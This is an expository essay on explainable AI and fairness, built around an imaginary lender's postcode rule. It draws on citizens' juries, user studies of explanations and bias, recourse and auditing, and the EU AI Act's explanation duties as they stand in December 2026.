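Citizens sometimes want to influence a system before anyone has built it. In early summer 2024, Meta told Facebook and Instagram users that it planned to train AI on their personal information. It didn't ask for their consent, though they could object through a process that several people found difficult. People had many reasons to dispute the plan even though there was no output to explain yet.

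In *Explainable AI (XAI) in a societal citizen perspective*, Vatn and Mikalef analysed six Norwegian news articles about the plan to learn what explainable AI might mean for citizens, whom they consider a neglected audience. They found three themes.

- **Power.** One politician said that Norway alone was unlikely to be able to influence technology companies. A headline announced that the minister for digitalisation "gets to meet" Meta, as if the company were doing the government a favour.
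- **Conflicting interests.** Articles set Meta's business interests against people's rights over their information, and the wish to keep up with technology against the need for trust.
- **Responsibility.** Although public authorities were involved, the articles suggested that it was ultimately up to each user to object. A legal adviser warned that many people wouldn't notice the change at all.

In mid-June, Meta postponed its plan after a request from the Irish data protection authority. The delay protected even people who had never heard of the plan, whereas a user's objection would have protected only their own data.

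Vatn and Mikalef chose the articles themselves and didn't ask any citizens what they wanted explained. They present their analysis as an interpretation, and six articles from one country can't establish what citizens in general need. But the articles suggest that a company could explain every technical detail of its model and still not address the dispute, which was over who would benefit from the data, who could refuse, and who was responsible for protecting people.

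### What people choose when someone asks them

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Researchers and the UK's data protection regulator asked the jurors how much explanation they wanted. Each jury brought together 18 people, selected to resemble the population of England, for five days of expert evidence and discussion.

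The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and making decisions in criminal justice. For each use, they voted for one of three systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave almost no explanation. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors.

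| Use | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | Almost no explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, most jurors wanted the most accurate system because it could save lives or avoid wasting a kidney. One group compared getting a transplant to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. For recruitment and criminal justice, most preferred to give up some accuracy for explanations, which they thought could help people do better in future and help others find bias. In the criminal justice case, 26 of the 36 jurors said it was at least fairly important for an individual to receive an explanation, compared with 10 in the stroke case.

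According to a summary by HeRC, a health research centre, most jurors also saw no general need to explain automated decisions to individuals where people wouldn't usually explain theirs. This counts against the view that the public always wants explanations. But it gives little support to a lender that wants to keep its formula secret, because a refused loan seems more like a rejected job application than a kidney transplant.

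But the jurors were voting on explanations for individuals. They already knew each system's purpose and accuracy, and they used that information to choose. The 33 votes for the unexplained kidney system therefore don't show that people would accept a system without knowing how often it makes mistakes. The juries' choices are better evidence that ordinary people can use such information sensibly, since the jurors weighed accuracy differently when the stakes changed.

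The votes also depended on the choices the organisers offered. They chose accuracy levels to make the trade-off clear rather than taking them from real systems, and an opaque system isn't always more accurate in practice. All three options were automated, so nobody could vote to leave the decision to a person. Kennedy notes that the regulator itself thought emphasising accuracy without saying enough about the systems' limitations might have made jurors too trusting.

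The regulator ICO (2019) concluded that no single approach to explanation suits every case, and considered giving organisations a list of explanation types to choose from. That is reasonable, but it leaves the choice to the organisation. If explainable AI is meant to serve society, the people affected should also have a say in that choice.

Later juries on a different subject suggest that people can support a project and still want to know more about it. Health Innovation Manchester's *More transparency key to better public support for health data sharing* describes three juries that each spent 36 hours considering how patient data was shared during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 87% and 100% of jurors at least broadly supported each of three national initiatives, but the juries also called for greater transparency.

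### Who can use the information, and who can abuse it

Most citizens don't have the time or training to study a credit model, so publishing thousands of lines of code doesn't make the system transparent to them. This is less of a problem for the five questions on the lender's page. People who understand that seasonal workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight can understand what was wrong with Robodebt, and they can leave harder questions to experts they trust.

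People differ in how well they can use even simple information, though. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where participants discussed a tool that explains to people why they can't rent an apartment. The participants expected brokers and experienced applicants to use the explanations to improve their next application, while people already at a disadvantage would keep being rejected. Changing the rule for accepting applicants could help both groups, including people who never read an explanation.

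Another objection is that people will game a system they understand. De Laat (2018) concludes in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* that, for now, systems should be fully transparent only to oversight bodies, and that extending full transparency to the general public is normally unwise. Lazar similarly suggests that when secrecy is necessary, organisations could explain their systems to the public's representatives. For example, a military should explain its use of AI to elected representatives in a secure setting, but not to its enemies.

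Secrecy suits only some information about a system. Knowing a lender's exact weights may help applicants game a score, but nobody can cheat by knowing how many mistakes the lender makes in each area, or that it ignores wrongful refusals. The lender could publish those facts and give the exact formula to an auditor. Publishing the Robodebt rule would mostly have helped honest people realise that they should send in their payslips.

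A drawback of confidential oversight is that the public must trust the overseers. If an auditor discovers an unfair rule but can't publish the finding or order a change, residents have no more control than before.

### When consultation is only for show

A company can invite people to discuss its system after it has made every important decision. It can also choose the experts, the options and the questions, and then announce that the public has approved. Even well-intentioned organisers influence the result, as the 2019 juries show.

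The workshop on explanations for outsiders had a similar weakness. Its 33 participants complained that developers rarely involve the people their systems affect, but none of them attended as one of those people. They were 15 people in machine learning development, 3 designers, 6 legal experts and 9 policymakers.

People affected by a system should therefore help to decide what the organisation explains, not just comment on explanations it has already written. Residents of a high-risk postcode might ask how old the default figures are, which a developer might not think to mention. They also need help from independent experts and the option to say no. If the lender asks residents only whether to divide the city into 50 risk areas or 100, it has already decided the question they care about most, which is whether to use risk areas at all.

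Binns's definition of accountability is a good standard here because it includes a penalty for inadequate reasons. A consultation gives residents some control if the lender has promised to drop the postcode rule when it can't answer their objections, or if a regulator can force it to. Without either, residents may spend several evenings learning about a system they can't change.

### Testing a system instead of explaining it

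Testing a system thoroughly may be more useful than explaining it. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* accepts that public reason applies to medicine but denies that it always requires explainable AI. The paper responds to Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher who wants the law to require organisations to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

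Doctors long used drugs such as lithium without understanding exactly how they work. The paper argues that the public can have good reasons to accept such a treatment, because clinical trials, safety regulators and health services examine it before patients receive it. If the same institutions test an opaque AI tool rigorously, doctors should be able to use it, at least when the risks are fairly low. The paper also points out that researchers have found bias in AI that nobody could explain.

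This is a strong case against demanding an account of a model's inner workings, but a weaker one against the societal aim, because someone has to choose the goal a system is tested against. The healthcare system that favoured patients with high costs could have passed any test of how well it predicted costs. The public had to know that the system used cost as a proxy for need before they could learn anything from the results about who was getting care.

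Tests are also harder to rely on outside medicine. Lazar accepts that people may reasonably choose an opaque treatment that works better than one their doctor can explain. That choice is reasonable because researchers can run trials, patients have reason to trust doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released. A lender likewise can't find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and its interests may conflict with theirs.

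Tests work best together with an explanation of the rule. An auditor who knew nothing about averaging could have discovered that many Robodebt debts were false by comparing 200 notices with people's payslips. An auditor who knew the rule could also have predicted who was likely to get the next false notice, and seen that the government could fix the problem by using people's real fortnightly earnings. Similarly, residents could complain once an audit showed that the lender refuses unusually many people in their area, but they would need to know about the postcode rule to demand that the lender remove it.

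## What fairness in deployment requires under each aim

Two people apply to the imaginary lender, each with an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000. One lives in an area with a postcode risk of 0, scores 5 and gets the loan. The other lives in an area with a risk of 2, scores 3 and doesn't. With the same debts, an income of 35,000 is enough for approval in the low-risk area, but applicants in the high-risk area need 45,000.

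If the officer who handles the refusal sees only the words "income too low", they have no reason to object, because the words are true and 40,000 may well look modest for the loan. The officer would have to see both files together to notice anything odd, and would then have to decide whether the extra 10,000 was unfair or a sensible response to a real difference in risk.

### Three ways to measure a fair result

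Researchers often judge fairness by comparing groups. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 that the applicant would repay, and S the lender's estimate of their chance of repaying. For two groups, a and b, three common definitions are:

- Demographic parity: the lender approves the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | b)
- Equal opportunity: among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, b)
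- Calibration: the lender's estimates are right on average in each group. P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b) = s

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) measure demographic parity in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* by dividing the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the advantaged group's. They note that US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

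Suppose 100 people apply from each area. In both areas, 90% of those who score 4 or more would repay, as would 40% of those who score below 4. The lender gives its officers these percentages as estimates and approves everyone who scores 4 or more.

| | Low-risk area | High-risk area |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and would repay | 72 | 36 |
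| Refused but would repay | 8 | 24 |

The estimates are calibrated, since the 90% and 40% figures are correct in both areas. But the lender approves 80% of applicants in the low-risk area and 40% in the high-risk one, a ratio of only 0.5. Equal opportunity fails too, because among people who would repay, the lender approves 90% in the low-risk area and 60% in the high-risk one.

To reach 90% in the high-risk area too, the lender would need to approve 18 more people who would repay. It can't tell them apart from the other low scorers, so it would have to approve about 45 low scorers, of whom 27 would default. It would then approve 85 people in the high-risk area and 80 in the low-risk one, so the approval rates still wouldn't match. It would also refuse low scorers in one area while lending to people with the same estimated chance of repaying in the other.

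The definitions conflict here because repayment rates differ between the areas and the lender can't predict perfectly. Even perfect predictions wouldn't produce demographic parity, since the lender would approve 80% of applicants from one area and 60% from the other.

Calibration requires only that the estimates be right, so it does not guarantee fair decisions. A lender could ignore income and debt and give all applicants their area's average repayment rate, 80% or 60%, and its estimates would be perfectly calibrated. If the lender required a 75% chance of repayment, it would refuse everyone in the high-risk area, including the 60 people who would repay.

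### What each aim asks of the lender

Calibration is the definition of fairness that matters most to a loan officer, because it lets the officer take an estimate at face value wherever the applicant lives. In the table, an officer is right to be 60% confident in each refusal in both areas, but three-quarters of the wrongful refusals are in the high-risk area. A lender can therefore achieve calibrated trust even when most of the mistakes affect one neighbourhood.

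People who would repay a loan have more reason to care about equal opportunity, while shopkeepers who depend on local credit may care about approval rates, regardless of who gets the loans. Serving the people decided about therefore leads to different fairness requirements than serving society.

| Whom the lender has to satisfy | What has to be true | What the lender could check in each area |
|---|---|---|
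| Loan officers, under the user-trust aim | They can spot and override unfair recommendations, and trust the formula no more than it deserves for any group | Whether the estimates are right, and how often overrides are |
| Applicants, under the societal aim | Explanations are equally accurate for every group, and recourse and appeals are equally usable | The accuracy of explanations, the change people need to qualify, and the success of appeals |
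| The affected public, under the societal aim | The lender can defend its purpose and the way approvals and mistakes are distributed, and someone can change or stop the formula | Approval rates and wrongful refusals, and who has acted on them |

The officers' requirement is stricter than it looks. Suppose the lender's default figures for the high-risk area are out of date, and 60% of the people it refuses there would repay. If officers still think 40% would, they would trust the formula too much about the applicants it treats worst.

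### Whether officers notice

Goyal and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the postcode case. They asked 350 online participants to predict, with the help of an AI, whether people would repay small loans on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented some details about the borrowers to build a biased model. The model used the borrower's gender for some participants and the borrower's university for others. Because the list of universities included women's colleges, university was a proxy for gender, much as a postcode can be a proxy for race. In each set of five men and five women, the model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time.

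Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed. People were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included university. In both cases, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, even though the charts made them slightly more accurate overall. Some apparently took the chart as information about the colleges. One participant who saw a women's college counted against a borrower wrote that the borrower "didn't go to a good college".

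A loan officer could easily make the same mistake. An officer who sees that postcode lowered the score may conclude that the applicant comes from a bad area, rather than that the formula unfairly penalizes people who live there.

After the first ten borrowers, Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some also learned which universities were mostly attended by women. Among people who had the charts and the university version of the model, this disclosure increased approvals for women and lowered accuracy by about 1%. But people who had both charts and disclosure made no fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the disclosure seems mostly to have undone the harm from the charts. One participant was unpersuaded, commenting that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

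The participants weren't professional lenders, and the study measured fairness by approval rates, which don't show whether the additional women would have repaid. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) looked at mistakes instead. In that study, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer each time and was right in 8 cases. All six of its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It classed three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

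One group saw only the recommendations. The other two saw the same recommendations with the most influential words highlighted. One of these groups saw highlights from a model that relied on words associated with gender, such as "husband", and the other saw highlights from a model that relied on words associated with the job, such as "kindergarten".

| | No explanation | Gendered words | Job-related words |
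|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 58.0% | 56.9% |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants took professors for teachers | 19 points | 10 points | Wider than without explanations |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The gap between women and men narrowed in the group that saw gendered words because people recognised more of the women professors and fewer of the men. They had not become better at finding the AI's mistakes.

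The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose officers begin to distrust the postcode rule, and approve more low scorers from the high-risk area and refuse more high scorers from the low-risk one. Wrongful refusals might fall from 24 to 18 in the high-risk area and rise from 8 to 14 in the low-risk area. This is more equal, and some people might prefer it. But the total is still 32, because six fewer people are wrongly refused in the high-risk area and six more in the low-risk area lose loans they would have repaid.

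The design of the experiment partly explains why accuracy didn't improve. Schoeffer and colleagues included twelve recommendations that followed stereotypes, of which six were right and six were wrong. Someone who overrode all twelve would have corrected six mistakes and made six new ones. If a system is usually right, overriding every such recommendation would do more harm than good. To improve accuracy, people would have needed some clue about which recommendations were wrong, and the highlighted words didn't provide one.

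Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without expertise to make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a picture of the AI's possible ethnic bias. People's decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the pictures than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without pictures was only marginal.

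However, Daish and colleagues generated the bias figures in the pictures at random rather than from a real model, and kept the recommendations balanced between groups, so participants couldn't have used the pictures to identify a biased recommendation. The study is better evidence that a reminder about bias makes people more careful. The researchers also gave each group the same mix of criminal histories, which removes the differences between groups that make the lender's choice difficult. A reminder may still be worth having, since it takes almost no effort to add.

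Even an alert officer would struggle to spot unfairness between groups, because it shows only across many decisions and the officer makes one at a time. An officer who approves four of ten applicants from the high-risk area can't tell from those files that the other area's approval rate is twice as high. The lender could help by showing the officer whether the same applicant would have been approved in a low-risk area. In the opening example, "approved at postcode risk 0" would be much more useful than "income too low".

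But if the officer decides the postcode rule is unfair, it makes little sense to override it for some applicants and not others. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a known bias in the model itself would be better, although organisations that buy their models may not be able to. The user-trust aim therefore requires that officers have both the authority to override a bad rule's results and a way to report the rule to someone who can change it.

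### Feeling that a decision is fair

As with trust, researchers often ask people about fairness instead of measuring it. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 online workers to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from a simple model that included race and was trained on data from COMPAS, the US tool for assessing defendants. Half the participants saw a version trained on the original data. The rest saw an equally accurate version trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias.

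Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions, including two for which changing the defendant's race could have changed the result in the original version. The explanations took one of four forms:

- how much each input counted in the model as a whole
- what share of past defendants with each characteristic had reoffended
- which changes to this defendant's details would have changed the prediction
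- what had happened to similar defendants in the past.

People rated the adjusted model as fairer and rated predictions that depended on race lower. They made this distinction more clearly when the explanation was about the particular defendant than when it described the model as a whole. A counterfactual that mentioned race was especially effective, but only for people who already believed using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the adjusted one.

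An explanation can show that race or postcode changed a result, but people still have to judge whether it should have. This is a reason to be careful about using officers' or customers' ratings as evidence of fairness. If the lender surveyed people who saw nothing wrong with judging applicants by their neighbours, they would rate its postcode rule as fair.

People's ratings of an AI's fairness can also change when its recommendations stay the same. Schoeffer and colleagues gave identical recommendations to the two groups that saw explanations, but people who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people who saw gendered words. People who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations and those who gave the highest overrode 31%, but neither group was better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. *When Should Humans Override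 AI?*, Gallaga's summary of the study, reports that the override rate was on average 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered words than with job-related ones.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found the same confusion throughout the field. It identified seven common claims about explanations and fairness. Some articles claimed that explanations make AI fair, without specifying how or for whom. Others claimed that explanations help people report unfairness, find its causes, reduce it, judge it for themselves, or adjust a system to their own idea of fairness. The seventh claim was that explanations make people feel that a system is fairer.

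Deck and colleagues doubt that this last effect is always desirable. They cite research in which people's views depended mainly on whether the result favoured them, and other research in which explanations raised perceived fairness even when people had reason to think the system was unfair. They suggest aiming for appropriate perceptions, so that people consider a system fair if and only if it is. This is the fairness equivalent of calibrated trust, so if the lender's formula is unfair, a good explanation should lower its fairness ratings.

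People can also mistake a fair model for an unfair one. Deck and colleagues discuss using standardised tests to predict success at college. Students from richer families can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things for different groups. A model that takes group membership into account might be fairer and more accurate than one that ignores it. But an explanation that showed the model using race would probably make people trust it less.

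### Explanations that work better for some groups

If the lender explains its decisions with a simplified model, that model may be more accurate for some applicants than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this by how often the simplified model gives the same result as the original:

fidelity = (cases in which the two models agree) / (all cases)

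They calculated this separately for different groups in four datasets on income, law students' chances of passing the bar exam, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained two kinds of model and explained them with four methods, including LIME and Shapley values.

Some of the differences were large. When LIME explained a neural network's predictions about the bar exam, its fidelity was 21 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than for students overall. For a network that predicted incomes, the difference between men and women was also about 21 points. But for predictions about intensive care and reoffending, LIME's differences were never more than 2.4 points. The size of the differences also depends on the measure. A measure based on how the models rank people, regardless of where the cut-off falls, gave an average difference of under 7 points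 between racial groups in the bar exam data.

Shapley values produced no differences in accuracy when the explanation included every input, but they did when it used only some of the inputs, as a short refusal letter would. The lender may therefore have to choose between a letter that everyone can read and one that is equally accurate for everyone.

High average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose the lender's simplified model reproduces all 100 decisions in the low-risk area but shows 20 of the 60 refusals in the high-risk area as approvals. The lender could advertise the model as 90% accurate, because it matches 180 of 200 decisions. Yet a fifth of the applicants in the high-risk area would get an explanation based on a decision the lender never made.

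It would also mislead anyone who used it to judge whether the lender is fair. According to the simplified model, the lender approves 80% of one area and 60% of the other, while the real figures are 80% and 40%. Balagopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If each error is the simplified model's result minus the original's, then

difference in approval rates (simplified) − difference in approval rates (original) = average error in group a − average error in group b

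In this example, the average error is 0 in the low-risk area and 20 points in the high-risk one, so the simplified model understates the real difference of 40 points by 20. If it had instead shown ten refusals as approvals and ten approvals as refusals, the errors would have cancelled out and the difference between the areas would have been right, but 20 people would have received wrong information about their own applications. The lender therefore needs to check both the direction of the errors and how many people they affect.

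Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to repair the explanations. A version of LIME that gave more weight to its own errors reduced the differences for neural networks in three of the four datasets. Giving each group equal weight when training a simplified decision tree mostly didn't help. Making the original model fairer usually did, but it could also make the model almost useless. When the researchers brought racial groups' predicted bar exam pass rates to within about one percentage point of each other, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass.

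A simulation by the same researchers suggests that people who rely on these explanations may make worse decisions about some groups. Since no repair worked everywhere, a lender can't assume that a popular method is equally accurate for all applicants. It has to test the method on its own model and report the results for each group.

### Unequal chances to fix a refusal

People given accurate explanations can still have very unequal prospects. Two more applicants each have an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000, and the lender refuses both. The one in the low-risk area scores 3 and needs 5,000 more in income, while the one in the high-risk area scores 1 and needs 15,000 more. Any comparison of approval rates would count both refusals the same.

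Deck and colleagues describe research that treats such differences in recourse as a separate kind of unfairness, measured by how far people in each group are from the line between approval and refusal. They also warn that a company can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide these differences. Better explanations can't remove them. Even if the lender sent both applicants clear, accurate and friendly letters, one would still have to increase their income by half unless the lender changed the formula.

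The same change takes some people more effort than others, so the lender should also track how many refused applicants from each area later qualify and how long it takes them.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, use the term epistemic fairness for an equal ability to understand explanations and act on them. They argue that giving groups comparable attributions is necessary for this but not enough. For instance, the lender might give everyone equally accurate reasons for a refusal but write them only in English, or accept appeals only by phone during working hours.

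Counting successful appeals could obscure this. Suppose that 4 of the 8 people wrongly refused in the low-risk area appeal and win, compared with 6 of the 24 in the high-risk area. The lender could truthfully report that most successful appeals come from the high-risk area. But only a quarter of the people wrongly refused there got their loans, compared with half in the low-risk area, leaving 18 people without a loan in the high-risk area and 4 in the low-risk one. To discover this, the lender would need to recheck a sample of refusals from people who never appealed.

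### Whether auditors can do better

Supporters of explainable AI can reasonably reply to these disappointing results that loan officers see one file at a time, while auditors can spend weeks examining thousands and query the model directly. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explanations strongly support fairness. It describes researchers who used LIME to examine models that predicted which young offenders would reoffend. The researchers found that the models relied largely on static variables, which are facts a person can't change, and looked for ways to reduce the bias.

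Auditors can find unequal results by comparing approval rates, but explanations can help them find the cause. Suppose an auditor takes the 100 applications from the high-risk area, changes the postcode risk from 2 to 0 and runs the formula again. If approvals rise from 40 to 65, the postcode rule accounts for 25 points of the 40-point gap between the areas, and differences in income and debt account for the other 15. The lender then knows what it could change and how much difference that would make.

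This test works because the auditor runs the lender's actual formula. An attribution from a separate, simplified model is weaker evidence. According to Deck and colleagues, researchers have shown that a model can be altered so that explanations give sensitive inputs less weight while the results for the affected groups get worse. A simplified model may also be least accurate for the group the auditor is worried about, as the false figure of 60% approvals shows.

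Auditors can misread accurate explanations as well. Deck and colleagues criticise studies that treat a low weight on race or gender as proof of fairness. An auditor who looked only for forbidden inputs would have approved the university version of the model in the loan experiment, which gave gender no weight but was still biased against women.

Auditors may need explanations more than critics allow when they check for equal opportunity. They can't observe it directly, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. The bottom row of the table of approvals and refusals is available only because the example is imaginary. An auditor who learns that the formula relies on ten-year-old default figures has good reason to suspect wrongful refusals before anyone can count them. The lender could then test the suspicion by updating the figures.

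Popoola and Sheppard argue that there is a more basic limit, because records of a model's behaviour can't establish whether its explanations are fair without causal assumptions. For example, incomes in the high-risk area may be low partly because lenders have refused local businesses for years. Using the same lender's records, an auditor who treats income as unrelated to postcode would attribute 15 points of the gap to the applicants' finances, while one who takes this history into account might attribute some of those points to earlier lending.

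Explanations can help auditors who start from results, test the real model and treat attributions as leads to investigate. But this is not evidence that showing explanations to loan officers makes lending fairer.

### A purpose to defend and the power to stop

Since no formula can satisfy every definition of fairness, the lender has to decide which mistakes to accept. In the example, it has at least three options for the high-risk area.

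| What the lender does | Wrongful refusals in the area | Additional bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the present rule | 24 | 0 |
| Approves 45 of the low scorers | 6 | 27 |
| Checks low scorers' rent payments and finds 15 who would repay | 9 | 0, if the check makes no mistakes |

Approving 45 low scorers could leave 27 people with debts they can't afford. Checking rent payments seems better for nearly everyone because it gives the lender better information about these applicants instead of just moving the approval line. But it costs money and requires people to hand over more personal data. A lender that compared only the first two options could truthfully say that fairness would mean more bad loans, without mentioning that it had never looked for better information.

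Residents could demand a public justification for this choice. They may also object to the product itself. Suppose the lender makes most of its money from late fees and designs its formula to find people who will pay them. It could satisfy demographic parity by selling equally bad loans in both areas.

Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explainable AI can't address many aspects of fairness, including unequal power, how the problem is framed, and who takes responsibility. This is true of software that explains individual outputs. An account of the system's purpose could at least reveal that the lender profits from late fees, but residents would still need a way to make the lender stop.

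One proposal is to let the people affected change the model themselves. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, developed a tool in workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, then tested it online with 388 others. They use "end-users" to mean ordinary people subject to loan decisions, not loan officers. The tool shows why a model made its predictions and lets people change how much each input counts if they think the result is unfair. In the imaginary lender's case, residents could use it to reduce the weight on postcode and see who would then get a loan.

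Nakao and colleagues offer people much more than an explanation, but their participants adjusted a prototype, and no lender had agreed to use their weights. Residents of different areas might also choose different weights, and someone would have to decide between them. A majority vote could favour the larger area over the one the formula treats worse.

Deck and colleagues mention six parts of a fair procedure from research on justice in organisations: consistency, accuracy, ethical standards, representation of the people affected, control of bias, and the ability to correct mistakes. They think explanations may sometimes help control bias, but that ethical standards and correction need other measures, such as openness about values and a process for appeals.

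The lender must be able to correct mistakes in its rules as well as in individual refusals. It could promise in advance to review the formula whenever one area's approval rate falls below 80% of another's. Approval rates of 40% and 80% would already trigger that review. It could also name a manager who must suspend the postcode rule unless there is a good public defence of it, and reopen earlier refusals if the rule is dropped.

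## What the law requires explanations to do

Residents can't rely on the lender to keep a promise to review its postcode rule, but the law in the European Union and the United States already requires lenders to explain some of their decisions. EU legislators wrote separate rules for loan officers and applicants. Applicants have done better so far, because their main rights already apply and courts have enforced them, while the rules for officers start in December 2027.

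The EU's AI Act of 2024 serves both trust in AI and fair treatment of the people it is used to make decisions about. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, presents the law as a way to ensure that Europeans can trust AI. It also notes that people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly.

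Suppose the imaginary lender operates in the EU and derived its weights from the records of past borrowers. If its managers had written the formula themselves, the Act might not apply, because recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt could fall outside the Act for that reason.

### Who receives what under the AI Act

The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for scoring people's credit. It has separate rules for providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them. A lender that uses a model it built itself is both.

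*Article 13*, in the current text on the EU's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the provider's duties to the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups. One reason for these requirements, given in *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to help deployers meet their own obligations. Article 13 gives applicants no right to any of this information. If a supplier warned the lender that the system's scores were less accurate in high-risk postcodes, the residents could not use the article to see the warning.

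*Article 14* concerns the people who oversee a system, such as loan officers. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is close to the careful version of the user-trust aim, but the stated purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the officer's understanding is meant to protect other people.

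Article 14 is weak because it covers what officers are able to do but sets no standard for how many errors they catch. In the hundred loan decisions, the officer who saw persuasive explanations let 16 wrongful refusals through. The lender could still show an inspector an explanation on every screen, a button for overriding the score and a training slide about automation bias. Explanations improved decisions little in experiments, so a regulator would learn more by asking the lender to test its officers on cases with known errors.

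*Article 27* requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The lender would have to identify the groups its formula is likely to affect, the specific harms they might suffer, and what it would do if those harms occurred, including how it would handle complaints. Of the four articles, this one comes closest to addressing the affected public. But the lender sends the results to a supervisory authority, and the article doesn't require it to publish them or to consult the residents of a high-risk postcode.

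Applicants get their own right from *Article 86*. Someone can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that

- has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and
- in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The second part is useful when an officer makes the final decision, because the applicant could learn what the officer added to the score. But the article doesn't require the lender to defend its rules. "Your area's risk score lowered your result, and the officer saw no reason to depart from it" might well be a sufficient answer.

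### What applies in December 2026

The EU planned to apply the rules for systems like the lender's from August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of them. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

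The table includes two other EU laws that already give applicants rights, and the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. That duty appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What they receive | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
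| AI Act, Article 13 | The lender | Instructions, including accuracy and risks | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Loan officers | The means to interpret and override scores | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Applicants | Notice that the lender uses a high-risk system | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | A supervisory authority | An assessment of the groups and rights at risk | Starts 2 December 2027 |
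| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicants who ask | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In application since 2 August 2026, but without practical effect |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15(1)(h) | Applicants who ask | The logic of an automated decision | Applies since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Applicants who ask | An explanation and a review by a person | Applies since 20 November 2026 |

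Article 86 began to apply in August, along with most of the Act, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter it belongs to. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual written before the amendment, gives that date for the new right. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national governments about the draft, concluded that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect because nobody was yet subject to it. The final law postpones the same classification rules, so this reasoning still holds, although only the courts can settle the matter.

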